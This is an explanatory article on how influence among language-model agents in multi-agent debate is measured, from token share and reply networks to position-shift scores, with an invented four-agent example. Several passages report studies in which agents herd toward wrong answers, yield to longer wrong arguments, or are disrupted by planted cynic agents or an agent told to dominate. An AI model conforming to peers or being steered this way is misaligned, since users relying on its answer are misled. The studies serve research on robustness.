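# Measuring influence among AI agents that deliberate together, and why influence is not reasoning quality

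## What influence means in a group of language-model agents

An agent is a large language model together with its instructions, a memory of what it has read and sometimes a set of tools. Since 2023, researchers have had several agents work on the same question and respond to one another, hoping the group will correct mistakes that a single model would not. They usually call this technique multi-agent debate. Deliberation is a broader term for any arrangement in which several agents state positions on one question, read one another's messages and may revise their positions over one or more rounds. A position is the answer or stance an agent holds at the end of a round.

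An agent's influence is the difference its participation makes to other agents' positions or to the group's result. This is hard to measure because it compares what happened with what would have happened without that agent's participation, and a transcript records only what happened. Much of the literature therefore uses "influence" to mean something easier to count.

### The usual protocol

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no agreed definition of debate, but most designs are variations on one scheme. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes that scheme. Each of N agents first answers the question alone. In every later round, each agent receives the question again, along with its own and its neighbours' answers from the previous round, and writes a new answer. After T rounds, a voting rule returns the most frequent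 final answer. If T is zero, the agents never see each other's answers and the procedure is a plain majority vote, so that vote is a natural baseline for judging what the discussion added.

In 72.2% of the 151 designs that Motger and colleagues distinguished, every agent hears every other agent. The agents write simultaneously in 47.0% of designs and take turns in 42.4%. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares these two arrangements on moral dilemmas, in discussions that end at consensus or after four rounds. When agents take turns, only the agent that opens the first round answers independently, because the others have already read at least one answer. Researchers who want the others' unaffected positions have to collect them in separate runs.

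A group of agents commonly reaches its final answer by voting, by talking until enough members agree, or by having one agent write it. Motger and colleagues found that the group decides in 52.3% of designs and a judge decides in 39.1%. Of the 97 designs with a formal decision rule, 46.4% used a majority vote and 20.6% used consensus. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) includes ranked ballots, a scheme in which each agent spreads up to 25 points over the candidate answers, and a judge that reads the agents' final solutions and composes a new one. In the experiments in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a separate Policy Writer agent redrafts the group's policy after each round, and its last draft is the result. A group's chair is an agent that runs the discussion, writes the final synthesis,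 or does both.

### Four uses of the word

Token share, which is an agent's share of all the text, and turn counts measure how much of a discussion an agent takes up. Neither measures whether other agents paid attention, and the agents that want to speak are not reliably the ones with something to add. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), agents working on the Wason task, a logic puzzle, bid for the right to speak on a scale from 1 (pass) to 5 (urgent). Agents holding a high-quality answer against the majority bid 2.228 on average, and the rest bid 1.854. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The rank-biserial correlation was 0.171, where 0 means neither group tends to outbid the other and 1 means one group always does.

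An agent can also draw attention, in the form of replies or of citations, which are messages that name or restate its contribution. A citation may accept the contribution or criticise it, so an agent can get attention without agreement. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) compares protocols for analysing macroeconomic events, and the one under which agents referred to their peers most often did not produce the most consensus. This hints that attention and agreement can also differ at the group level. Because the study compares protocols rather than agents, it cannot show that a much-cited agent is a weak one.

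Influence can also mean changing what other agents think. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) credit an agent each time another agent moves closer to the first agent's stance from the previous round, with more credit if the agent that moved justifies the change well. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) applies a simpler test to political and social questions, comparing the opinion each agent formed alone with the one it holds at its last turn.

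Finally, an agent can change the result. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one and looked at questions on which the two sides gave different answers when asked separately. A side prevailed if the group ended on its answer. They excluded questions on which the group settled on a third answer, which left about 45% of all questions.

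An agent has influence in the causal sense only if it changes other agents' positions or the result. Room and attention are proxies, which may help cause such a change or may just accompany it. Room does seem to help. Anthis and colleagues found that the final policy came closer to a simulated person's wishes when that person told their agent to write longer messages. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) found that a wrong peer lowered the deciding agent's accuracy more when the peer argued at greater length. Still, room is not itself influence, because an agent may write nine hundred words without changing anyone's position.

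Counting position shifts or wins does not by itself establish a cause either, because an agent that moves towards a peer's answer might have got there unaided. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) included a reflection control, in which the same agents ran for the same number of rounds without seeing their peers' messages. One of the three models changed its answers for the worse often enough that its accuracy fell. The weaker models in Xu and colleagues' tally might likewise have come round to the stronger model's answer on a second look. But Xu and colleagues also kept the models, questions and protocol fixed and changed only who spoke first. The stronger model prevailed less often when it spoke after the weaker ones, which supports a causal reading.

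An agent can also have influence in one of the two causal senses without the other. In a group of five where four already agree, persuading the fifth changes that agent's position but not the majority answer. A chair that writes the synthesis can put a view into the final text without having persuaded any other agent to share it.

"The result" also needs to be defined. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, treat an agent's importance as the effect of intervening on it, and argue that this figure is meaningless unless the intervention and the outcome are specified. In systems with a coordinating agent, importance was concentrated in a few indispensable roles when measured by deleting agents, but spread more widely when measured by swapping their underlying models. In a group of medical agents, some members that raised diagnostic accuracy lowered the group's ethics score,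 so which agent matters most depends on the outcome being measured.

### Being right, reasoning well and persuading

An influential agent need not be correct. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents playing a naming game, in which a population has to settle on a label for something. The labels are meaningless five-letter strings, so none is correct. The standard version has 24 agents, eight each from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. Each agent's memory starts with 20 copies of its own model's label. At every step, a randomly chosen speaker says one label and a randomly chosen listener adds it to its memory, dropping the oldest entry. The prompt mentions neither a reward nor a goal of agreeing. In all seven model families tested, the population settled most often on the strongest model's label. With two models and two labels, the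 larger model's label won between 67% and 83% of trials, depending on the family, compared with 50% expected by chance. The advantage was much less clear among three models of similar size from different families, whose labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials.

Agents in this game give no reasons, so the game also separates influence from persuasiveness, the capacity to move others by what one says. The strong model keeps repeating the most common label in its memory while weaker models waver, and Minegishi and colleagues attribute its influence to this consistency. It is unclear how far this carries over to agents that exchange paragraphs of argument, because agents in the game exchange only single labels. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) found that stronger persuasive tendencies did not consistently go with better group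 outcomes when agents played games with hidden roles. A persuasive player can steer the group but also attracts suspicion.

Reasoning quality is how well an agent's stated reasons support its answer, whether or not they persuade anyone. An agent that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time without reasoning at all. An agent that reads a dose from a misprinted table but does every step of the calculation correctly reasons well and gets the wrong dose. Checking answers against a key would reward the first agent when it guessed right and mark down the second, so reasoning has to be graded separately. Pitre and colleagues do this with a language model that sees the question and the earlier turns and scores each message between 0 and 1.

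Such a grade applies to the text and may reveal little about how the agent reached its answer. Batra and colleagues made agents answer right after reading what their peers wrote, before writing any reasoning of their own. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the answer changes seen with debate had already happened by that point, compared with 22.3% of the changes in the reflection control. In many of these cases, the argument that followed seems to elaborate on a choice the agent had already made.

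### Agreement as evidence

Influence matters because people treat a group's agreement as a reason to believe its answer, and sometimes they are right to. Suppose three agents each answer a two-option question correctly 70% of the time, independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.343 and all three are wrong with probability 0.027, so when they agree, their answer is correct about 93% of the time. If two of them instead copy the first, all three always agree, but their answer is correct only 70% of the time. Someone who sees only that the agents agree can't tell whether they answered independently or copied.

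Agents that have read one another's output fall somewhere between these cases. Batra and colleagues estimated where by measuring ρ, the correlation between agents' being right or wrong on the same question, and converting it into a number of effective independent voters with the formula 3 / (1 + 2ρ). The formula gives three voters when errors are independent and one when the agents always succeed or fail together. On questions where the agents had at first disagreed, three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, which corresponds to a ρ of at least 0.9, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the reflection control. In three-round runs, debate raised the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points over that control. The models were small, with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, and all three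 agents in a group were copies of one model, so the exact figures may not hold for larger or mixed groups.

Choi and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect something like this. They model an agent's belief as a set of tallies, one for each possible answer, and each peer's answer adds one to the matching tally. If all agents start with the same belief, and the correct answer holds a share p of the tallies, then on average a share p of the incoming answers will be correct, and adding them leaves the expected share at p. This makes the share a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. Chance can still move the tallies towards one answer, so agreement may grow while the expected belief in the correct answer does not change. Their experiments with five agents on seven benchmarks are consistent with this model. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72%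 accuracy, the best version of debate 74%, and a majority vote without discussion 77%.

The model counts peers only as votes, so it leaves out the exchange of arguments that deliberation is supposed to provide. Batra and colleagues found that a peer's reasoning, with the final answer removed, influenced agents more than the answer alone did. If arguments influence agents, good ones could in principle make the group more accurate than its initial vote, but that depends on whose arguments the others adopt. When one agent's position has spread to the rest, the unanimous answer is about as reliable as that agent's judgement was, and the vote count doesn't show how reliable that is.

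### An invented example

This made-up example uses numbers small enough to check by hand. Four agents, A to D, answer a question with options P, Q, R and S, where Q is correct. They deliberate for three rounds with C as chair, and an independent grader outside the group scores each agent's reasoning from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Tokens written | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
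| A | 900 | R | P | P | 0.5 |
| B | 500 | S | S | P | 0.6 |
| C (chair) | 400 | P | P | P | 0.4 |
| D | 200 | Q | Q | P | 0.9 |

The agents write eight replies over rounds 2 and 3:

| Agent replying | Replies go to |
|---|---|
| A | B, C |
| B | C, D |
| C | B, B |
| D | B, A |

A talks most. B gets the most replies, four of the eight. C is followed most, since the other three all end on the position it held from the start, but it has the lowest reasoning score. D reasons best and is the only agent to start with the correct answer, but it gives that answer up in the last round. All four agents therefore finish with the same wrong answer.

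Even here, the record doesn't show what caused the agents to move. A may have moved to P because of what C wrote, or may have reconsidered and dropped R on its own. Two agents were already on P by the time B and D moved, so B and D may have been responding to C, to A, or to the fact that two agents agreed.

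## Talking, being answered and being cited

In the invented discussion, agent A wrote 900 of the 2,000 tokens, so its token share is 0.45. B's share is 0.25, C's is 0.20 and D's is 0.10. In general, if agent i wrote tᵢ tokens, its token share is tᵢ divided by the total for all agents. The measure is popular partly because anyone with a transcript can calculate it without interpreting the messages.

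### Choices behind a token count

An agent's share of the discussion depends on which tokens are counted. Many models generate reasoning before they write a reply, and their peers usually receive only the reply. Suppose D had produced 1,800 tokens of hidden reasoning in addition to its 200 visible ones, while the others had produced none. Counting hidden tokens would raise D's share from 0.10 to 0.53 and change it from the quietest agent to the most talkative. Hidden tokens matter for the cost of a discussion, but visible text is the better choice for measuring influence because peers cannot react to text they never receive.

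Models from different families divide text into tokens differently, so in a mixed group the same paragraph may be counted as longer when one model writes it than when another does. Counting every message's tokens with the same tokenizer, or counting words instead, avoids this.

Counting turns instead of tokens gives a different result again. Each agent in the example writes once per round, so each has a quarter of the turns. Turns are split equally in any design where all agents write simultaneously, so turn counts are informative only if agents can stay silent or compete to speak.

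Participants who send similar numbers of messages can still write very different amounts. *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) placed one language-model agent among human players in each of 21 online games of Mafia, in which a secret minority tries to outlast the other players and everyone votes each day to remove a suspect. In a day's discussion, the agent sent an average of 4.28 messages and a human player 4.54, but the agent's messages averaged 10.67 words and the human players' 4.19. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 46 words for the agent and 19 for a person, so the agent wrote more than twice as much as the average human player despite sending slightly fewer messages.

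The researchers' program also partly determined the agent's message rate. It prompted the agent to speak up when its share of the messages fell below 1/n, where n is the number of active players, and to listen more when its share rose above that. Many designs influence how much agents talk. For example, if every agent has a limit of 150 words and uses all of them, their token shares will be nearly equal regardless of how the agents differ.

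Even without a length limit, message length depends on the task and the assigned role. In *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, Becker (2024) gave six tasks to groups of three agents with expert personas. The agents averaged about 129 tokens per message when translating and 35 when summarising news articles. Within the summarising task, a "legal expert" wrote about 28 tokens per message and a "sports journalist" about 46. On tasks that required writing a text, agents in the centre of the communication structure also tended to write more. A high token share may therefore reflect an agent's assigned role or its place in the communication structure.

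### Why talkative members look like leaders

The idea of inferring influence from how much someone talks comes from research on people. Schmid Mast's (2002) meta-analysis, *Dominance as expressed and inferred through speaking time*, found a reliable link between speaking time and dominance. The link was stronger in studies where observers inferred dominance from how long someone spoke than in studies of whether dominant people speak longer. It was also stronger in larger groups.

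Some researchers have proposed the "babble hypothesis", which holds that whether a group comes to see someone as its leader depends only on how much that person talks, not on the quality of what they say. In *Testing the babble hypothesis*, MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020) found that speaking time had a direct effect on leader emergence even after they accounted for intelligence, personality and gender. This supports the claim that quantity matters, but it does not show that quality is irrelevant, since both could have an effect. A member of the team adds, in Fisher College of Business' *Speaking Time and Leadership*, that even ineffective or counterproductive communication may create an impression of good leadership if there is enough of it.

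It is hard to tell whether speaking time leads to status or results from it. The outlet Silicon Canals points out that a group can make one member talk more by asking them questions and waiting for the answers, so speaking time may be a result of status. MacLaren and colleagues used a two-stage statistical method to separate speaking time from the traits and roles that might produce it, but no such method can remove every unmeasured feature of a live conversation. *Signaling with babble?*, a later study by Loignon, Bergeron and colleagues, examined 38 teams on a simulated climb of Mount Everest. Members who spoke more on average came across more as leaders, but variability in speaking time did not show the same pattern.

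These results may not carry over to language-model agents, for two reasons. First, they concern whom people *perceive* as a leader, and agents in a typical debate never choose one. Second, speaking time is scarce in a meeting because one person's speech keeps the others silent. When agents write simultaneously, A's 900 tokens don't limit how much D can write, though they may leave D less room in the text that every agent has to read in the next round.

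Becker tested whether agents agree more readily with longer messages by correlating the length of each response with the number of agents that agreed immediately after it. Most tasks showed little or no correlation. The exception was summarising, with a rank correlation of 0.17 for the length of the whole response and 0.13 for the length of the proposed summary. Becker suggests that a longer summary has more room to satisfy every agent's preferences, even though the instructions asked for a single sentence. If so, the other agents were responding to the extra content rather than to length itself.

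These results come from 2024 models, and most of the discussions ended within three turns, so there was often little disagreement for a long message to overcome. A correlation also does not show whether length itself caused the agreement. Experiments that lengthen a peer's wrong argument while keeping its conclusion can test this better.

In the Mafia games, Eckhaus and colleagues found that players most often voted out whoever had sent the most messages in that phase. This looks like the reverse of the babble effect, but those players may have come under suspicion first and then written more to defend themselves. Nearly all the voters were human, so the result mostly shows how people treat a talkative player in a game of deception.

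### The reply network

An agent can raise its token share by itself, but it receives replies only if other agents answer it. Researchers can map these replies as a network, with one arrow per reply from the agent replying to the agent it answers. A threaded forum records these links automatically. In a debate where each agent reads all its peers' messages before writing its own, the agents can fill in a "replying to" field, or a person or a classifying model can infer from the text whom each message answers. A message that answers two peers may count as one reply to each or as half a reply to each.

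An agent's reply share is the fraction of all replies in the discussion that it receives. In the example, B receives four of the eight replies, so its reply share is 0.50. C's share is 0.25, and A and D have 0.125 each, even though A wrote almost half of the text.

An agent's share of replies should be judged against the number it could have received. B wrote two of the eight replies and could not answer itself, so the four it received are two-thirds of the six available. The communication structure can restrict who replies to whom much further. In one of Becker's arrangements, a central agent exchanges messages with two others that never interact with each other. The outer agents can only answer the central one, so it has a high reply share whatever it writes.

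An agent's score also depends on whether repeated replies count. Two of the four replies B receives come from C. If the network records only whether one agent ever answered another, the eight replies reduce to seven links, and B receives three of them, a share of 0.43. Counting each link once keeps one persistent respondent from inflating an agent's score, but it gives a long exchange the same weight as a single reply.

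### How unequal is the attention?

The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, summarises how unevenly replies are distributed over a group. It is the sum of the differences between every pair of agents' reply counts, divided by the number of agents times the total number of replies. For four agents with reply counts of 1, 4, 2 and 1, the differences are 3, 1, 0, 2, 3 and 1, which add up to 10, so the Gini coefficient is 10 / (4 × 8) = 0.3125. It would be 0 if all four received the same number of replies, and 0.75 if one agent received them all.

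Chance alone produces inequality when there are only a few replies. If each agent in the example had sent its two replies to randomly chosen peers, the Gini coefficient would have averaged about 0.28. The observed value of 0.3125 is barely higher, so it gives little reason to think that this group favoured anyone.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) shows how to deal with this, although it measures the popularity of songs rather than of agents. It borrows its design from Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people picked songs, some of them after seeing how popular each song was with earlier participants. The new study used 48 songs and populations drawn from 13 language models. The average Gini coefficient was 0.706 under weak social influence and 0.794 under strong influence. Without any influence it was 0.446, because the models favoured some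 songs on their own, compared with a human benchmark of 0.187. The study drew repeated samples from the independent choices, each as large as an influence group, so that a difference in sample size would not be mistaken for herding. Compared with this baseline, strong influence increased inequality in all 13 models and weak influence in all but one.

On Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, attention is far more concentrated than in any small debate. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts and 11.25 million comments over 61 days. The most active 1% of agents wrote 31.7% of the posts (Gini coefficient 0.746). The top 1% of authors, who may not be the same agents, received 56.8% of the comments. In a network linking each commenter to the post's author, the Gini coefficient of incoming links was 0.934. Because comments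 were more concentrated than posts, differences in how much agents write could fully explain the inequality in attention only if agents who wrote more received disproportionately more comments.

Part of this is noise from automation. Ayan found that 62.8% of posts were short machine-readable commands for creating digital tokens, not meant as conversation. More than half of all comments (52.8%) were on 0.16% of posts, and short, formulaic messages from a handful of bots dominated those threads. Only 6.6% of comments replied to another comment. Moltbook's agents have no shared question to settle, and people may be operating some of them, so the figures describe an audience more than a deliberating group.

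### Being answered by agents that others answer

Reply share gives every reply the same weight, while a random-walk centrality gives more weight to replies from agents that receive many replies. The walk follows a hypothetical reader who starts at any agent, picks one of that agent's replies at random, moves to the agent that reply answers, and repeats this indefinitely. An agent's centrality is the fraction of time the reader spends at that agent.

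In the example, a, b, c and d are these fractions for A, B, C and D. Only D answers A, with one of its two replies, so a = d/2. Only B answers D, also with one of its two replies, so d = b/2. C receives half of A's replies and half of B's, so c = a/2 + b/2. B receives half of A's, all of C's and half of D's, so b = a/2 + c + d/2. Because the fractions must add up to 1, the solution is 2/19 for A, 8/19 for B, 5/19 for C and 4/19 for D.

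| Agent | Token share | Replies received | Reply share | Random-walk centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.25 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.421 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.263 |
| D | 0.10 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.211 |

A and D each receive one reply, but D's centrality is twice A's. The reply to D comes from B, where the imaginary reader spends 42% of the time, and half of those visits lead on to D. The reply to A comes from D, where the reader spends 21% of the time.

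This makes the measure fragile in small groups. If B had sent that one reply to A instead of D, nobody would have answered D, and D's centrality would have dropped from 0.211 to zero. A's would have risen to 0.222. The calculation can also get stuck if an agent receives replies but writes none, because the reader has no reply to follow. Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by a similar walk over links, solves this by occasionally jumping to a random page, and a researcher can do the same with agents.

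A more serious problem is that a reply can be an objection. Links to a web page often work as recommendations, so it makes sense for a page to gain standing from links on well-linked pages. But B's reply to D may be a refutation, and the random walk would still raise D's score. B's own score may also come from objections. No other agent in the example ever adopts B's original answer, S, and B itself abandons it in the last round.

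### Replies as a sign of disagreement

Some evidence suggests that disagreement draws replies. In the preprint *The Spiral of Attention*, Covas planted disruptive agents in groups of language-model agents. Some were cynics, which responded with emotional negativity, and others were contrarians, which raised logical objections. Control groups had no disruptive agent. Covas ran 32 sessions across four conditions. Excluding the first round, whose messages opened the topic, 1,152 messages could count as replies. Each agent would have received 25% of the replies if they had been evenly distributed, but the cynic drew 60.8% and the contrarian 34.4%.

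The Gini coefficient was 0.385 in groups with a cynic, 0.118 in groups with a contrarian and 0.026 in the control groups. The difference between the cynic groups and the controls was more than seven times the typical variation between sessions. That is a very large effect by the standards of research on people, but repeated runs of the same prompts may vary very little. The size of the effect therefore indicates that the result is stable in this setup, but does not establish that cynics have the same effect elsewhere.

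The sessions averaged 36 counted messages. If each message had answered one randomly chosen peer in a group of four, the Gini coefficient would have averaged about 0.13. The cynic groups are far above this figure, but the contrarian groups are not. The contrarian may still have had a real effect, because it received more replies than its peers on average, whereas chance would favour a different agent in each session. The control figure is more puzzling because it is well below 0.13. The control agents seem to have spread their replies more evenly than random choice would, perhaps because the protocol or the prompt encouraged them to answer each peer in turn. If so, the cynic disrupted a pattern of replies that was unusually even to begin with.

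According to Covas, the other agents answered the cynic's dissent without adopting it, a pattern the preprint calls "defensive mobilization". It contrasts this with the spiral of silence, Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory that people who think they are in the minority tend to keep quiet. The cynic had the highest response centrality in its group but apparently won nobody over. It still influenced the discussion in a looser sense, because the others responded to it rather than to each other, which could affect the group's result even if no agent took the cynic's side.

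A cynic and a contrarian differ in more than emotion, so the gap between 60.8% and 34.4% may reflect how extreme or provocative the two roles were. Outsiders have to ask Covas for the data and scripts, which makes it harder to check how the study identified replies.

People, too, tend to answer those they disagree with. Buder et al. (2023), in *Online interaction turns the congeniality bias into an uncongeniality bias*, ran three experiments in a discussion forum with 320 participants in total, mostly students. The more a comment conflicted with a participant's own attitude, the more likely the participant was to reply. Language models have learned from a great deal of human conversation, including forums, so agents may have a similar habit.

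A second study of Moltbook found that negative posts drew more replies than neutral or positive ones. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) used a classifier to label almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive. Negative posts received 1.54 comments on average, compared with 0.43 for neutral posts and 0.38 for positive ones. Replies to negative posts and comments were mostly neutral (53.4%), while 29.7% were negative and 17.0% positive. Randomly reassigning the replies to different posts and comments reduced the negative share to about 20%, so negativity carried over to some extent.

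Negative posts averaged 3.6 times as many comments as neutral posts, but this ratio probably overstates how strongly agents react to tone. The analysis covers the whole archive, and the token-minting commands that Ayan identified most likely count as neutral. Only 8.2% of these commands received any comment, so they would lower the neutral average. The archive also contains far fewer comments than Ayan collected over a shorter period (1.5 million against 11.25 million), and it is unclear whether the missing comments are spread evenly across negative, neutral and positive posts. Positive posts are less likely to include minting commands, so comparing negative posts with them avoids part of the first problem, and the ratio is still about four to one. But negative and positive posts may also differ in topic or author, and either could explain some of the extra comments.

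### Citations

An agent often replies to the same agent it cites, but it can also reply to B while using a point that D made. B then receives the reply and D receives the citation, so citations follow ideas a little more closely than replies do.

The cleanest way to detect references between agents' outputs is to have the protocol record them. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) did this with groups of 8 to 512 agents, all running the same model, working on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. Every intermediate output, which they call a claim, carried a list of the earlier claims it referred to. The record also stated whether the agent was revising a claim, contradicting it, merging several claims into one, or delegating part of the work. Researchers can then count how many agents contradicted a given claim without guessing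 from the wording.

Citations that accept an agent's claims and citations that reject them need separate counts. Suppose D accepts a fact that B supplied, while A and C cite B three times between them to reject its case for S. A plain total gives B four citations, which suggests some importance but hides the three rejections. Subtracting rejections from acceptances gives −2, which ranks B below an agent that nobody cited. The net score also treats an agent with five acceptances and five rejections the same as one that nobody cited. A single message can accept B's fact and dispute its conclusion, so the coding works better for individual claims than for whole messages.

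Venkatesh and Cui found that 68% of the runs with the most intense activity failed at the task. Failed runs had a larger share of contradictions and a smaller share of merges than successful ones, a difference that would not show in a count that treated every reference alike. The association does not prove that contradictions caused the failures, since hard tasks may produce more of both.

The same study found that references accumulate on claims that already have some. Venkatesh and Cui model the probability that an agent picks up a claim as proportional to x^β, where x is the amount of earlier activity around the claim and β measures how strongly past attention attracts more. If β is 0, all claims are equally likely to be picked up. If β is 1, a claim with four earlier references is four times as likely to attract the next one as a claim with one, and if β is 2, it is sixteen times as likely.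 Activity was also more concentrated in settings with a higher estimated β, with a correlation of 0.97 between β and the share of activity that came from the most active tenth of agents.

This is a reason not to read citation counts as a ranking of ability. All the agents ran the same model with the same prompt, so large differences between them must be partly due to timing, position or luck. An early claim has more time to collect references, and each reference makes the next more likely. Alternatively, some claims may have been better and attracted references throughout, which would produce a similar pattern even if past attention had no effect. Venkatesh and Cui's term "intellectual elites" can also mislead, because their concentration measure counts the claims an agent *produces*, which is closer to token share than to citations received.

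Most transcripts contain no such record, so researchers have to find citations in ordinary prose. Searching for names is precise when agents write "as B argued", but it misses "the second proposal" and "the point about cost", and it picks up courtesies that don't refer to any idea. Another method is to convert messages into numerical vectors that represent their meaning and look for pairs with similar vectors, but this signal can be weak. In Ayan's data, comments on Moltbook had an average similarity of 0.182 to the posts they answered and 0.117 to randomly chosen posts, on a scale where identical texts score 1. With 50,000 pairs of each kind, this difference was ample evidence that agents respond to the topic, but it is too small to be of much use in deciding whether one particular message restates another. Agents debating a single question would also all be on the same topic. A language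 model can judge each pair more finely, provided that someone checks a sample of its decisions against human coding.

Influence is hardest to detect when one agent uses another's point without crediting it. Suppose D points out in round 1 that the figures in the question are in pounds, not kilograms, and this leads A to convert them in round 2 without mentioning D. A search for names would miss D's influence. A search for similar wording might find the match, but A could have noticed the units by itself, which is especially plausible if A and D are copies of one model and tend to notice the same things. An agent whose points everyone quickly treats as common knowledge may therefore have a good deal of influence but few citations.

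## Adopted proposals and changed positions

Adoption can reveal influence that citation counts miss. An agent's answer, proposal or fact is adopted when another agent takes it up or it appears in the group's final text. Adopted answers, proposals and facts can come from different agents. For example, a group might settle on agent C's answer but rely mostly on agent D's facts in its final text.

### Answers that peers take over

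The simplest test compares an agent's new answer with its peers' answers from the previous round. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, count an adoption when an agent changes its answer to one that a peer had already given. They gave five copies of GPT-4o questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, and followed up on those where the copies disagreed. Agents that saw only their peers' answers changed their own in 2,436 of 5,200 cases, but 295 of those changes were to an answer that no peer had given. When agents also saw their peers' reasoning, 38 of roughly 2,630 changes were to an answer that no peer had given. A match doesn't prove that the peer caused the change, since the agents also revised 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone.

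### An influence score built from position shifts

Pitre and colleagues turn such changes into a score for each agent. In their debates on policy and politics, an agent's stance is a whole number from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Agent i earns a credit whenever another agent, j, moves closer to the stance i held in the previous round. If i stood at 2 and j moves from −1 to 1, the distance shrinks from 3 to 1, so i earns a credit. The researchers multiply each credit by q, the reasoning score from 0 to 1 that a judging model gives j's message. Adding up the credits from all other agents, in every round after the first, gives i's influence:

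Iᵢ = Σ_{j≠i} Σ_{t=2…T} qⱼ(t) × 1[ |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t−1)| < |xⱼ(t−1) − xᵢ(t−1)| ]

Here xⱼ(t) is j's stance in round t, and the term 1[…] equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't.

The next step is to divide each agent's influence by the group's total, which gives a share pᵢ. The entropy of these shares, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how evenly influence is spread. It is zero if one agent has all the influence and log N if N agents have equal shares. Influence asymmetry is then

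Asymmetry = 1 − H / log N

and runs from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (one agent has everything). If nobody moves, the total is zero and the shares have no value.

Multiple-choice answers have no distances between them. For these, agent i earns a credit when another agent switches to the answer that i gave in the previous round. The invented discussion has three such switches. With every quality weight set to 1, they produce these credits:

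| Round | Switch | Who gave that answer one round earlier | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, from R to P | C | C: 1 |
| 3 | B, from S to P | A and C | A: 1, C: 1 |
| 3 | D, from Q to P | A and C | A: 1, C: 1 |

C has three credits and A has two, so their shares are 0.6 and 0.4. The entropy is 0.673 and log 4 is 1.386, so the asymmetry is 1 − 0.673/1.386, or about 0.51. It would be 0.50 if A and C had equal shares, so they led the discussion almost jointly.

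That description is doubtful, because A copied P from C. If B and D were following C, A deserves no credit and the asymmetry should be 1. But if A persuaded them with a new argument for P, it deserves its two credits. The formula cannot distinguish these cases, because it uses only who held an answer one round earlier. The five-point scale has the same problem. An agent that moves from 2 to 1 gets closer to everyone at 1 or below, so a peer at −2 gets as much credit as a peer at 1, whose stance the agent now shares.

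The quality weight has a different flaw, which is that it uses the reasoning score of the agent that switches instead of the agent it follows. If the reasoning scores in the example apply to every message an agent writes, A's switch is worth 0.5, B's 0.6 and D's 0.9, which gives C a total of 2.0 and A a total of 1.5. C's own score of 0.4 is not used. The largest contribution comes from D, the best reasoner, when it gives up the correct answer. Weighting by the switching agent's score is useful because it discounts agents that give in without explanation. But an agent that persuades everyone with a bare assertion can still get full credit if its followers justify themselves well. Using the followed agent's score from the previous round would give C 1.2 and A 1.0 instead.

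### How the score performed

Pitre and colleagues tested the measure on three sets of debates. In the first, agents in complementary roles such as sceptic, verifier and synthesiser debated 100 MMLU-Pro questions. In the second, on city planning, agents drew on interviews with Miami stakeholders from non-profits, private industry, public agencies and academia. In the third, on politics, agents played senators or other party-aligned figures. The models were GPT-4o, Qwen-2.5-14B and Gemini-1.5-Pro, all now well behind the frontier. Each debate ran for up to five rounds and stopped early if the agents agreed. If they never agreed, a moderator chose the final answer.

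As a first check, the researchers told one agent in the political debates to dominate. Evenness of influence (asymmetry reversed, so higher is better) fell by 83%, while their measures of other qualities fell by 26% to 34%. The evenness score therefore responds strongly to the kind of domination it was designed to detect.

For each of the two subjects without correct answers, three human annotators then judged 60 pairs of debate transcripts, choosing the better deliberation in each pair. The researchers recorded how often a measure favoured the same debate as the majority of annotators, excluding ties. Chance agreement would be 50%.

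| Measure | City planning | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 49–53% | 48–52% |
| Consensus reached | 53–57% | 51–55% |
| Score from a judging model | 58–63% | 56–60% |
| Evenness of influence | 70–76% | 65–70% |

The ranges cover the three models and a mixed group. Evenness did much better than length or consensus, but the instructions favoured it by telling annotators to consider "fairness of influence". The result shows that the formula roughly matches what people see when they look for fairness, but not that they would have valued fairness without the prompt. The comparison also concerns only whole debates. Annotators weren't asked which agent had been influential, so the study didn't test the individual scores Iᵢ against human judgement.

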